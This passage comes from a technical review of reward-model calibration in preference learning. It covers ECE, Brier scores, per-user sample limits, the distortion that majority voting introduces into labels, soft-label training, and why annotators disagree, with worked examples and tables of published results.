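The calibration term is the average squared difference between a prediction and the observed share among all comparisons that received that prediction. Resolution is the average squared distance of those observed shares from 50%. It is high if the model finds pairs where one response clearly wins. For the 100 pairs in the earlier table, the calibration term is 0.0085 and the resolution is 0.028, which gives a Brier score of about 0.231. Replacing all the predictions with 50% would improve the ECE from 0.07 to 0 but worsen the Brier score to 0.25.

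The table compares three models on the firm and mild users, assuming unlimited data. All three have perfect pooled calibration.

| Model | Pooled ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 50% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Predicts 75% for everyone | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.56 |
| Predicts each user's true probability | 0 | 0.1025 | 0.1475 | 0.44 |

### Measuring error in probability bounds

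Some reward models give each response a range of scores instead of a single score. A common method is to train several models and use the spread of their scores. *RewardUQ* turns these ranges into bounds on the probability that response a is preferred to response b. The upper bound uses the highest plausible score for a and the lowest for b, and the lower bound uses the lowest for a and the highest for b. If a's score is 1.10 above b's and the combined uncertainty of the two scores is ±1.00, the score gap lies between 0.10 and 2.10, and the probability lies between 52% and 89%.

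The framework measures such bounds by the expected bound calibration error. It works like ECE but counts only violations:

EBCE = Σ (n_m / n) · max( lower bound_m − observed_m, 0 )

If the lower bounds in a bin average 52%, the bin's error is 4 points when people choose the response 48% of the time and zero when they choose it 60% of the time. Upper bounds don't need a separate measure, because on symmetrised pairs an upper bound for a over b also gives a lower bound for b over a.

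A low EBCE may mean only that the bounds are wide, since bounds of 0% and 100% would never be violated. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts confident predictions, which are pairs where the two responses' score ranges do not overlap. Its ranking score rises with the share of pairs on which a model is confident and right, and falls with the share on which it is confident and wrong. To choose training settings, the researchers discarded those with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01, then ranked the rest by this score. Two of the starting models they examined closely, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, produced reward models with an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01 on RewardBench.

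These bounds describe uncertainty from limited training data, not disagreement between users. *RewardUQ* assumes one underlying reward function and treats the remaining variation in choices as random. As the pooled data from the firm and mild users grew, well-behaved bounds would narrow toward the pooled 75%.

### More than two responses

Systems often choose among more than two responses, as in best-of-N sampling. A reward model's scores then imply probabilities for whole rankings. The usual way to derive them is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry. It fills first place by picking a response with probability proportional to e raised to its score, then fills each later place the same way from the remaining responses.

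*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) defines a hierarchy of calibration standards for such predictions. The strictest, full-rank calibration, requires that among all cases where a model predicts the same probabilities for the possible rankings, each ranking occurs as often as predicted. Sub-k calibration applies this requirement to the relative order of any k items, so sub-2 calibration is the pairwise calibration discussed so far. Top-k calibration applies it to which items take the first k places and in what order. Full-rank calibration implies the other two, but no other implication holds among the three.

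When users' preferences differ, a reward model can be calibrated on every pair of answers and still be wrong about how often each answer is a user's favourite. Suppose half of users rank a short answer above a medium one and the medium one above a long one, while the other half rank them in reverse. Each answer wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so a reward model that gives all three the same score predicts 50% for every pair and is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But under the Plackett–Luce model, equal scores give each answer a one-in-three chance of being a user's favourite, when the medium answer is nobody's favourite and the other two are each the favourite of half the users.

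The reverse can happen too. In an example from Thies and colleagues, all six rankings of items 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, but the model assigns probability one third to each of 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 3-1-2. Each item comes first a third of the time, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts that item 1 beats item 2 two thirds of the time, when the true figure is one half.

Thies and colleagues found a similar gap in real data, including rankings of films and political parties. A method that learned each pair separately was well calibrated on pairs, but the Plackett–Luce model they built from its predictions was poorly calibrated. They also ran a top-1 test, which checks whether reward models identify the best of four responses as often as their predicted probabilities imply.

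ECE becomes less useful as rankings get longer. Five items have 120 possible rankings, and fifteen have about 1.3 trillion. Most predicted probabilities are then so small that their absolute difference from the observed frequency is close to zero, even for a bad model. Thies and colleagues recommend starting with pairs. An ECE above about 0.1 on pairs rules out good calibration on longer rankings, while a lower ECE is reason to test rankings of three items.

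### How little one user's choices reveal

Per-user calibration applies the same idea to one person's choices, but with only a few choices, chance produces large apparent errors. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 70% chance that a user will choose one response over another, and the user makes ten such choices. The chance that the user picks the favored response exactly seven times is only about one in four. On average, the observed share differs from 70% by about 11 percentage points, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

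| Choices in the bin | Average apparent error of a perfect 70% prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |

Halving the error in a user's measured calibration takes about four times as many choices. Dividing the user's choices among several bins increases the error because each bin has fewer of them.

PRISM was designed to record individual preferences, but it contains little data per person. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected 8,011 conversations, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.7 conversations per user. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, and participants rated up to four responses to their opening message and two at each later turn. Four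 ratings yield six comparison pairs and two yield one, so a typical user supplies at most about 48 pairs.

Those pairs provide less information than 48 separate choices, because if a participant rates a above b and b above c, the preference for a over c follows. Many pairs are also unsuitable for testing personalisation. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. After filtering, the median PRISM user had 22 pairs and the median Chatbot Arena user had 7. *Drift* (2025), which personalises a language model's text as the model generates it, gives a limit of 50 instances per PRISM user and describes this as too few to build a reliable reference reward model for each person.

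Filtering also affects what a calibration test would measure. Ryan and colleagues removed PRISM pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10 points on the 100-point scale, and kept those on which five automated judges disagreed strongly. Both steps suit a test of ranking accuracy. But removing pairs with similar ratings probably leaves choices that are more consistent than users' choices in general, so a model calibrated on all pairs could look underconfident on the benchmark.

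### Combining evidence from many users

Each user supplies so little data that any practical test has to combine users. The simplest way is to put everyone's choices into the same bins. This leaves little noise, but users' errors can still cancel, even if the model is personalised. Suppose a user-conditioned reward model has learned that one user likes short answers and another likes long ones, and it predicts a 75% chance that each will choose the preferred length. The first user actually does so 95% of the time and the second 55% of the time. The model ranks the answers correctly for both users and has a pooled ECE of zero, but its predictions are 20 points off for each of them. A low pooled ECE therefore does not show that a personalised model is calibrated for each user.

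The usual accuracy measures would not reveal this error either. Lee and colleagues mainly measure ranking accuracy over all users' test pairs, and Ryan and colleagues also use pairwise accuracy. A pooled Brier score is more informative because it would improve if a model learned how firm each user's preferences are, but it doesn't isolate calibration. A model that predicted 99% for the firm user and 65% for the mild one would be overconfident about both, yet it would score about 0.153, better than the pooled model's 0.1875.

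A developer can instead measure calibration within groups of users, such as age groups or people who have preferred similar answers before. Fifty users with 22 pairs each provide 1,100 comparisons. If these were spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would show an apparent error of around 0.03. However, this method still hides differences within a group. If every age group contains as many firm users as mild ones, the pooled model has no calibration error in any group.

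The relevant groups may also be unknown in advance. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes a way to find them for classifiers. The method learns a representation in which inputs with similar calibration errors lie close together, then averages the difference between outcome and prediction over neighbouring inputs. It was tested on 10,000 simulated cases in three clusters. The model was underconfident in one cluster, calibrated in another and overconfident in the third, yet its overall reliability diagram looked almost perfect. The estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. For a reward model, the input would have to include information about the user, because otherwise two users who saw the same pair would get the same estimate. The method also needs enough cases in each neighbourhood. With too few, it could fit the randomness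 of single choices, so the paper adds a penalty to prevent this.

Another option is to calculate an error for each user and average the results. Adding more users does not remove the small-sample bias, because every user's apparent error counts as positive whichever way chance pushed it. A thousand perfectly predicted users with ten choices each at 70% would still have an average error of 0.11. Squared errors allow a simple correction. If a user chooses a response with observed frequency f over k choices, and the model predicts p, the corrected squared error is:

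(f − p)² − f(1 − f) / (k − 1)

The subtracted term estimates how much of the squared difference is due to chance. For a single user, the result is often meaningless. If eight of a user's ten choices match the model's predictions when its probabilities implied seven, the result is −0.008, although a squared difference can't be negative. Over many users, the estimate's positive and negative errors cancel. The next table gives the expected results for a large population of firm and mild users with ten choices each.

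| Measure | Pooled model, 75% for everyone | Model with each user's true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | 0 | 0 |
| ECE within age groups that mix both types equally | 0 | 0 |
| Average per-user error, uncorrected | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Square root of the average corrected squared error | 0.20 | 0 |

The uncorrected average ranks the two models correctly but makes the perfect one look miscalibrated. The corrected measure gives the right value for both. It requires at least two choices per user in the same bin. Like any average, it can hide a small group of users for whom the model is badly wrong, and it cannot identify who they are.

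Reporting the worst group's error avoids averaging over groups, but the group with the largest apparent error is often a small one with unusual data. Guy and colleagues therefore divide each group's Kuiper statistic by the noise expected from a perfectly calibrated model, then take the largest result. In their experiments, the measure was mostly noise without this step. They also suggest requiring more than about nine observations per group, which would exclude the median Chatbot Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark.

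The adjustment weights each group's error roughly in proportion to the square root of the group's size, so errors in small groups count for less. A user with 25 of 10,000 comparisons gets one twentieth of the weight of the full population. An error of 0.40 for that user counts as 0.02, which ranks below an error of 0.03 for the whole population. The measure finds the group with the strongest evidence of miscalibration, which may not be the group with the largest error.

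In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, Futami and Ishida (2026) give small groups even less weight, because they multiply each group's error by its share of the data before taking the maximum. They show that when only some of the positive cases have labels, the estimation error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. Treating each of the benchmark's 723 PRISM users as a separate group, instead of using one group, would less than double this error. But an average user supplies only 0.14% of the pairs, so that user's weighted error would be at most 0.0014 even if every prediction for them were completely wrong.

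## What is found when ranking accuracy and calibration are measured on the same models

Nearly all published measurements of reward-model calibration pool many people's choices, because individual users supply so few. In these measurements, two reward models can rank pairs about equally well while one has twice the other's ECE. The studies compare datasets or benchmark categories instead of people, so they provide much less evidence about errors for individual users.

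### An early check on helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2022, the researchers who collected the Helpful & Harmless dataset checked whether their reward models' scores matched crowdworkers' choices. For the helpful part of the dataset, workers chatted with a language model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful response. The researchers held out 35% of about 140,000 comparisons, grouped these pairs by score gap, and compared how often workers had preferred the higher-scored response with how often the logistic function predicts they would. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated, while one trained on both kinds was slightly underconfident.

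This check measured pooled calibration on fairly clear preferences. Workers could rate how strongly they preferred a response, and the dataset left out comparisons with the weakest rating. The researchers also limited their conclusion to people whom the crowdworkers represent well. At one stage, about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80% of the data. If that share held for the 86,000 comparisons in the first part of the dataset, these workers averaged about 3,400 choices each. That would be plenty for measuring calibration per user, but the published curves combine all workers.

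### Mixing five datasets

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, made the most detailed comparison of accuracy and calibration on mixed preference data. They used five sets of comparisons: the helpful and harmless parts of the dataset above, conversations from OASST1, web-assisted answers from WebGPT, and summaries. For each base model, they trained one reward model per dataset and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset. They then trained a single reward model on all five datasets, with about 40,000 pairs from each. The base models were Pythia with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and LLaMA2 with 7 billion, and an appendix adds LLaMA2 with 13 billion. They computed ECE with ten bins.

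| Base model | Accuracy, separate models | Accuracy, mixed model | ECE, separate models | ECE, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 65.5% | 62.6% | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 65.4% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 69.4% | 70.1% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 70.9% | 70.9% | 0.028 | 0.056 |

The table's accuracies are means calculated from the paper's figures for the five test sets. Some of the averages printed in the paper differ from these by up to 0.7 points. Mixing the datasets lowered accuracy by about 3 points for the smallest model but did not lower it for the two LLaMA2 models. It raised the ECE for every base model and doubled it for the largest.

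Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger reward models can reduce the harm from mixing diverse preferences. Their results support this for accuracy but not for calibration. The gap in ECE between separate and mixed training was 0.018 and 0.011 for the two Pythia models, and 0.024 and 0.029 for the two LLaMA2 models. The larger models apparently learned to rank all five kinds of pairs without learning how firm the preferences were in each kind.

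The study shows that training on varied data can harm calibration while leaving accuracy intact, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from differences between people. The five datasets contain different tasks, and a reward model can usually distinguish a request for a summary from an attempt to provoke a harmful answer. In principle, it could therefore learn the right probabilities for each dataset from the prompt alone. Without information about the user, it can't learn the right probabilities for both a firm and a mild user who ask the same question. Each dataset also combines many annotators, so even the separate models average over people.

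### Extreme scores and reweighting

Zeng and colleagues attribute high calibration error to "over-rewarding". They treat each score as the sum of a shared reward, which reflects preferences common to all datasets, and a drift specific to some of them. As training widens score gaps, it increases the drift along with the shared reward, so some pairs end up with extreme gaps.

Their remedy, Multi-Objective Reward learning (MORE), adjusts how much each dataset counts at each training step. A batch contains 16 pairs from each of the five datasets. For each dataset, the method computes the gradient, the direction in which its pairs would change the model's parameters. To save computation, it does this only for the final layer, which outputs the score. It then finds the nonnegative weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the five gradients as small as possible, and trains the model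 on the five losses with these weights. If one dataset pushes a parameter up by 3 and another pushes it down by 1, weights of 1/4 and 3/4 cancel the two pushes. With equal weights, the parameter would still go up. A push that all datasets share can't be cancelled this way, so the model should mostly learn what they have in common.

Compared with ordinary mixing, MORE lowered the ECE over the five datasets for all four base models. It fell from 0.054 to 0.036 for the smallest model and from 0.056 to 0.050 for the largest, while average accuracy changed by less than a point. The next table gives the ECE separately for the helpful and harmless test sets, along with the average size of the gaps that were statistical outliers among the pairs each model ranked correctly.

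| Base model and test set | ECE, separate | ECE, mixed | ECE, MORE | Extreme gap, separate | Extreme gap, mixed | Extreme gap, MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, helpful | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 1.4B, harmless | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 2.8B, helpful | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 2.8B, harmless | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
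| LLaMA2 7B, helpful | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA2 7B, harmless | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.08 |

MORE had the lowest ECE in every row. Its average over all five datasets was no lower than that of the separate models, so it must have done worse than them on the other three datasets combined. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the datasets share preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

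The table fits the over-rewarding explanation less well. Mixing the datasets made the extreme gaps smaller in five of six rows but raised the ECE in three of those five. For the Pythia models, MORE reduced the ECE while hardly changing the extreme gaps. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The 2022 check found slight underconfidence after mixing, the opposite of what over-rewarding would produce.

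### How far to trust these error values

Zeng and colleagues do not say how they ordered the two responses in each pair when they computed ECE, but they cannot have made the mistake of always listing the chosen response first. A model with 65% accuracy gives the chosen response a probability below 50% in 35% of pairs. With that ordering, those pairs alone would add at least 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 to the ECE, which is several times the values for the trained models.

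The reported ECEs are hard to reconcile with the reported score gaps. The LLaMA2 7B model trained with MORE ranked 71.9% of the helpful pairs correctly. Its extreme gaps averaged 0.81 on pairs it ranked correctly and 0.55 on pairs it ranked wrongly, or probabilities of 69% and 63%. If all other gaps were smaller, the model's average confidence in the higher-scored response was at most 68%. The ECE can't be less than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so it should be at least 0.04, but the reported value is 0.008. Either the printed gaps are on a different scale from the ones used for the ECE, or the calculation differed from the formula in the paper. If the printed gaps are right, this model was underconfident. The same calculation presumably produced all the ECEs, so comparisons between training methods may still be informative, but comparing these values with ECEs from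 other papers would be unwise.

Several differences in the second table could also be due to chance. The helpful and harmless test sets contain about 2,300 pairs each, and even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of around 0.01 on a set of that size. These differences are no larger than that. The rise in ECE from mixing is more convincing in the first table, where it is larger and appears for all four base models.

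ECE can be misleading on its own. Zeng and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of the five separate models. With LLaMA2 13B, the averaged scores had an ECE of 0.047 but ranked only 53.4% of pairs correctly, barely better than a coin flip. The single mixed model had a worse ECE of 0.056 but ranked 70.9% correctly.

### Calibration and the quality of the trained policy

Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting ECE mainly because they found that it predicts the quality of the policy trained with the reward model. They had Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, write four responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. Policies trained with a MORE reward model won 44–45% of comparisons against those trained with an ordinary mixed one, and lost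 32–34%. In each case the two reward models' accuracies on the helpful and harmless pairs were within a point of each other, but the MORE model's ECE was 38–50% lower. In a second experiment, which used reward models trained on two to five of the datasets, those with a lower ECE again produced better policies according to GPT-4.

However, the lower ECE can't itself have caused the improvement. Picking the best of four responses depends only on the order of their scores, so rescaling the scores could change the ECE greatly and Alpaca would still train on the same responses. The MORE models must therefore have ranked Alpaca's responses differently, and accuracy on the held-out pairs did not reveal this difference. ECE may help detect such differences, but the experiment doesn't show that correcting a reward model's calibration would improve the policy.

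The same experiment gave mixed results on perplexity, which is lower the better a language model predicts a text. With MORE, perplexity fell from 15–17 to 12–13 on the helpful data but rose slightly on the harmless data for all three base models. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this training method, so the link may not hold for reinforcement learning, where the size of a score matters too. GPT-4 also applied one standard of quality to every answer, so its verdicts don't show whether individual users were better served.

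### Benchmarks with one right answer

Thies and colleagues have since measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark in which each prompt comes with four responses, one of them correct. They converted each model's scores for the four responses into probabilities that each response was the best, pooled these probabilities over all prompts and computed ECE with ten bins. They left out the Ties category, in which several responses can be correct.

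Models with higher leaderboard scores tended to be better calibrated. The correlation was strong, but a model can still do well on one measure and worse on the other. It was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a reward model detects off-topic answers. It was weakest for Math and for Precise IF, which tests whether a response obeys exact instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that answers about safety or relevance can be partly right, so a model's confidence can follow their quality, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong.

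Part of the overall correlation may come from how ECE is calculated. Suppose a reward model always gives its top-ranked of four responses a probability of nearly 100%. If that response is correct 80% of the time, its predicted probability is 20 points too high, and those for the other three are about 7 points too low on average. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.10. A model that also gives its top-ranked response nearly 100% but is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.05. Among overconfident models, ECE can therefore fall as accuracy rises even if none of them estimates uncertainty any better.

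The same caution applies to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The probability that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first exceeds a rating drawn for the second. A further training step uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to shift each response's probability towards ratings 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. The paper measured calibration on RewardBench after merging the nine ratings into these three tiers, using labels that GPT-4o and people had checked.

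| Model, 32 billion parameters | Accuracy in the calibration test | ECE | Overall RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, the starting model | 69.6% | 26.7% | not given |
| Ordinal reward model | 81.0% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| Ordinal reward model with tier labels | 90.9% | 5.2% | 88.9% |

Accuracy and calibration seem to improve together here. If all three models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was the sum of accuracy and ECE, or about 96%, 92% and 96%. The last model's average confidence would then be about the same as the first's, and its ECE would be lower only because it was more accurate.

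The accuracy in the calibration test is probably not ranking accuracy either. The two ordinal models' overall RewardBench scores, which measure how well they rank responses, are quite different from it and fall from 91.3% to 88.9% when the tier labels are added. Adding the labels seems to have made the model better at placing responses in the right tier, and better calibrated about it, but slightly worse at ranking. If so, this is another case in which calibration and ranking accuracy moved in different directions.

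*WildReward* (2026), a reward model trained on people's everyday conversations with chatbots, had an ECE below 3% on another benchmark, RM-Bench. The researchers fitted two parameters on half the data and measured calibration on the other half, so the result describes the adjusted probabilities, not the original scores. Rankings were more reliable when the score gap was larger. When the researchers kept only the pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of the total, accuracy rose to 87%.

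All these benchmarks treat one response, or one quality label, as correct for everyone. They test whether a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is useful for mathematics or factual questions. But suppose 75% of users prefer a short answer and the benchmark marks that answer as correct. A reward model that predicts 75% matches the users' preferences exactly, yet the benchmark would count it as underconfident, and a model that predicts 100% would look better calibrated.

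### Differences between individual users

No published study appears to report how calibration error varies across real individual users. The nearest is by Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, who examined how differently PRISM participants use a rating scale. Raj trained one reward model on pooled preference pairs and then fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 participants:

rating = slope × score + offset

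Participants gave the ratings on PRISM's 100-point scale. The offset shows how generously a participant rates in general, and the slope shows how many rating points correspond to a one-unit difference in score for that participant. Because a typical participant gave few ratings, the method pulls each participant's line towards the population's average line, more strongly for those who gave fewer ratings.

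Participants' lines differed considerably, with an estimated standard deviation of about 11 rating points for the offsets and about 5 points per unit of score for the slopes. Using individual lines instead of one shared line reduced the typical error in predicting held-out ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Ranking accuracy stayed at 68.34%, because a line with a positive slope keeps a person's responses in the same order. Predictions improved for 72% of participants and worsened for the rest.

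Most of this improvement has little to do with preference probabilities. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for adjusting both offsets and slopes. An offset shifts a person's ratings of both responses equally, so it cancels out of the score gap. Only differences in slope resemble the differences between firm and mild users.

Raj also measured log loss on preference pairs, which comes closer to measuring per-user calibration. The individual lines reduced log loss by 5.7% on average, but the median pair barely changed, so a minority of users accounted for the gain. This would be consistent with a shared scale that suits most people fairly well and a few badly. Raj attributes the gain to users with unusual offsets, although offsets should cancel when one person compares two items. Log loss also depends on how informative the predictions are, so the result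 doesn't show how many points off the probabilities were for any user.

Demographic groups explained almost none of the variation in slopes and offsets. Raj compared both with participants' age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and offset remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. Checking a reward model's calibration by age group or region could therefore miss most of the differences in how individuals use the scale.

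## How disagreement among annotators is lost, and models that keep it

In some datasets, several people judge the same pair of responses, so the raw data show how much they disagree. Developers usually reduce these votes to a single label before training. This makes the reward model overconfident even about what the population as a whole prefers.

### How majority voting inflates confidence

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and a developer asks five randomly chosen annotators. A gets at least three of the five votes with probability

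0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.84

If the developer keeps only the winner, A becomes the label for 84% of such pairs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels predicts 84%, with a score gap of 1.64 instead of 0.85.

| Share of people who prefer A | Majority of 3 picks A | Majority of 5 picks A | Majority of 9 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
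| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Asking more annotators makes the problem worse. A larger panel measures the split in preferences more precisely, but its majority vote is further from that split. The inflation affects only datasets that collect several judgements per pair and then discard the minority's, because with one annotator there is no vote to take.

To detect the inflation, the developer has to compare predictions with individual votes. Ranking accuracy doesn't reveal it, because the majority still favours the response most people prefer. A pooled calibration check doesn't reveal it either if the test labels are also majority votes, since A wins 84% of those too. For the firm and mild users described earlier, who choose A 95% and 55% of the time, majority labels from five annotators would raise the prediction from 75% to 90%. That is 5 points too low for firm users and 35 points too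 high for mild ones.

Whether 84% is a mistake depends on what the label represents. If A is factually correct and each annotator recognises this 70% of the time, the majority of five is right 84% of the time, so 84% is the right confidence in its verdict. For such questions, the raw vote share understates the chance that the majority is right. When four of five such annotators agree, the share is 80%, but the chance that they are right is 93%. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found this underconfidence across 39 datasets in which each item had a known correct label, with an average ECE of 0.12 for vote shares. Majority voting is a sensible way to recover a fact from careless annotators, but it goes wrong when the dissenters really prefer the other response.

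### Training on every vote

A developer can preserve disagreement by treating each vote as a separate training example, or by replacing the 0-or-1 outcome in the log loss with a soft label, the fraction of annotators who chose a response. The loss on a soft label is the average of the losses on the individual votes, so the two approaches differ only in how much weight a pair with many annotators gets. In both, expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true share of annotators who prefer the response. A soft label from five votes is noisy, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points when the true share is 70%. This noise averages out over many pairs, but the inflation from majority labels does not.

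Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels from the same datasets. They tested the models on RewardBench, where each pair has one correct answer, and on PPE-P, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers. These are the results for two of the datasets, with a base model of 3 billion parameters:

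| Training data and test | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Brier score, soft labels | Brier score, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels gave better Brier scores on people's choices. For a third dataset, PersonalLLM, they reduced the log loss on PPE-P from 1.251 to 0.729. But predicting 50% for every pair would give a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69, and some of the soft-label models were still too confident on these unfamiliar pairs to do better than that. Majority labels have the better Brier score in only one row, for RewardBench, where greater confidence improves the score if the model is usually right.

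Collecting several votes per pair may also be a poor use of money. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read two responses and estimate the share of people who would prefer the second. A judge that only names a winner does badly at this task. If 70% of people prefer one response, naming it has an expected Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for answering 70% (lower is better). With a budget of 50,000 votes, the researchers compared collecting ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts with collecting one vote on each of 50,000. The single votes worked better. For one base model, the mean squared distance from the shares in a separate test set was 0.076 with single votes and 0.097 with soft labels based on ten votes.

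The training method may explain part of the difference, because the soft-label judges learned by imitating the correct answer, while the single-vote judges learned by reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward. A second complication is that the votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered as randomly chosen personas.

A soft label corrects the probability for the population, but when that probability is near 50%, a single score gap can't distinguish between everyone being indifferent and half strongly preferring each response. Fang and colleagues found that models trained on soft labels have smaller score gaps than those trained on majority labels, so disagreement looks the same as a weak preference.

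### Why annotators disagree

Dissenting votes are worth keeping only if they reflect more than annotator error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this using the individual annotations from two datasets that had previously been public only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 response pairs and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. The paper treats a one-point difference in these ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

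A pair counted as divided if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded possible reasons for the disagreement, with more than one allowed per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
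| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of limited capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
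| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Neither is wrong, so more annotators would not reveal a correct choice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste causes most of the disagreement, and that factors such as length, complexity and how annotators read an unclear prompt contribute to over 75% of it.

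The samples were small, and the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts. When three of them labelled the same 50 pairs per dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.59 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study also doesn't show whether an annotator would make the same choice again. Someone who hardly cares about length might pick the long answer today and the short one tomorrow, and either vote could look like a difference in taste when compared with another annotator's.

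### What standard reward models predict for divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on each dataset, using either aggregated labels or every annotation. They compared the models' predictions on test pairs where annotators agreed with those on pairs where annotators were divided. For Bradley–Terry models, the table gives the average predicted probability that the response the model scores higher is preferred. For HelpSteer2, they also trained regression models to predict the 1-to-5 ratings, and the last two columns give the average difference between the predicted ratings of the two responses.

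| Test pairs | MultiPref, aggregated | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, aggregated | HelpSteer2, every vote | Ratings, aggregated | Ratings, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 | 0.811 | 0.676 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.340 |
| Divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.706 | 0.573 |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.834 | 0.692 |
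| All | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 0.683 | 0.565 |

Training on every vote lowered confidence in every row, as expected from the arithmetic of majority voting, but did little to separate agreed pairs from divided ones. On MultiPref, the model trained on every vote gave 67% to agreed preferences and 66% to divided pairs. The models were clearly less confident about ties. On HelpSteer2, they were also 3 to 4 points less confident about divided pairs than about agreed ones, so the failure was less complete there than on MultiPref. The regression models predicted larger rating differences for the most sharply divided pairs than for agreed ones.

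These figures alone do not prove that the models are miscalibrated, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the pairs by the votes they received. Suppose 75% of people prefer one response in every pair. Four annotators would then be unanimous on 32% of the pairs and split on the rest by chance. A perfect model would predict 75% for both kinds of pair. The similar predictions are a failure only to the extent that a model could predict disagreement from the text of a pair.

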